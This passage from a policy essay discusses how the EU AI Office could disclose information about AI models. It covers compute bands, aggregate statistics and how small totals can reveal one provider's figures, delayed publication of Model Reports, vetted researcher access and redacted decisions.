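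By this reasoning, the public should get compute bands, the names of ordinary datasets, capability scores and failure rates. Unusual sources, detailed outputs and the design of safeguards are better shared with vetted researchers. The AI Office needs all of it. EU law currently requires providers to publish only the dataset names.

### Middle ways

Aggregate statistics let the AI Office inform the public without exposing one company, but they need care when there are few companies. Suppose four providers each report the training compute of their largest model, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

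40 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 50

If the Office published the total, the provider with 5 could subtract its own figure and conclude that the largest model used at most 45, which is only 12.5% above the true value. Statistical agencies withhold totals that one contributor dominates for this reason. The Office could instead publish the number of models in each band, here three between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and one above. It could do the same for tests by outside evaluators.

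Delayed publication works well for commercial secrets because they lose value over time. If the value of a training method to competitors halved every six months, a quarter would remain after a year and about 6% after two. The Commission could therefore require companies to publish most of a Model Report after 12 or 18 months, except for any passage they showed was still valuable. A fixed delay works poorly for details of safeguards, because an old filter may still protect a current model. For those details, the delay should start when the company replaces the filter or fixes the weakness the report describes.

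Vetted access would give qualified researchers information that the public cannot have. The DSA already provides for it, and courts do something similar with protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts examine confidential material under strict conditions. xAI's motion cites one such order, from a lawsuit against OpenAI, as evidence that training data deserves secrecy, but these orders also show that outsiders can inspect a secret without making it public. The AI Office could provide a secure room where researchers read Model Reports, and let them publish their conclusions after a check for dangerous details. The main risk is that the Office or the companies would choose only friendly researchers, so an independent body should select them.

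Hattingh suggests that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of the public interest in training data. This argument is more convincing if the regulator explains what it did with the information. In competition cases, the Commission publishes its decisions with business secrets removed, so readers can still follow the reasoning. The AI Office could do the same whenever it accepts that a model poses no systemic risk, closes an investigation or makes a provider's commitments binding. It could also publish its answers to requests for documents, including which exception it relied on, so later applicants would know whether to address commercial interests or security.
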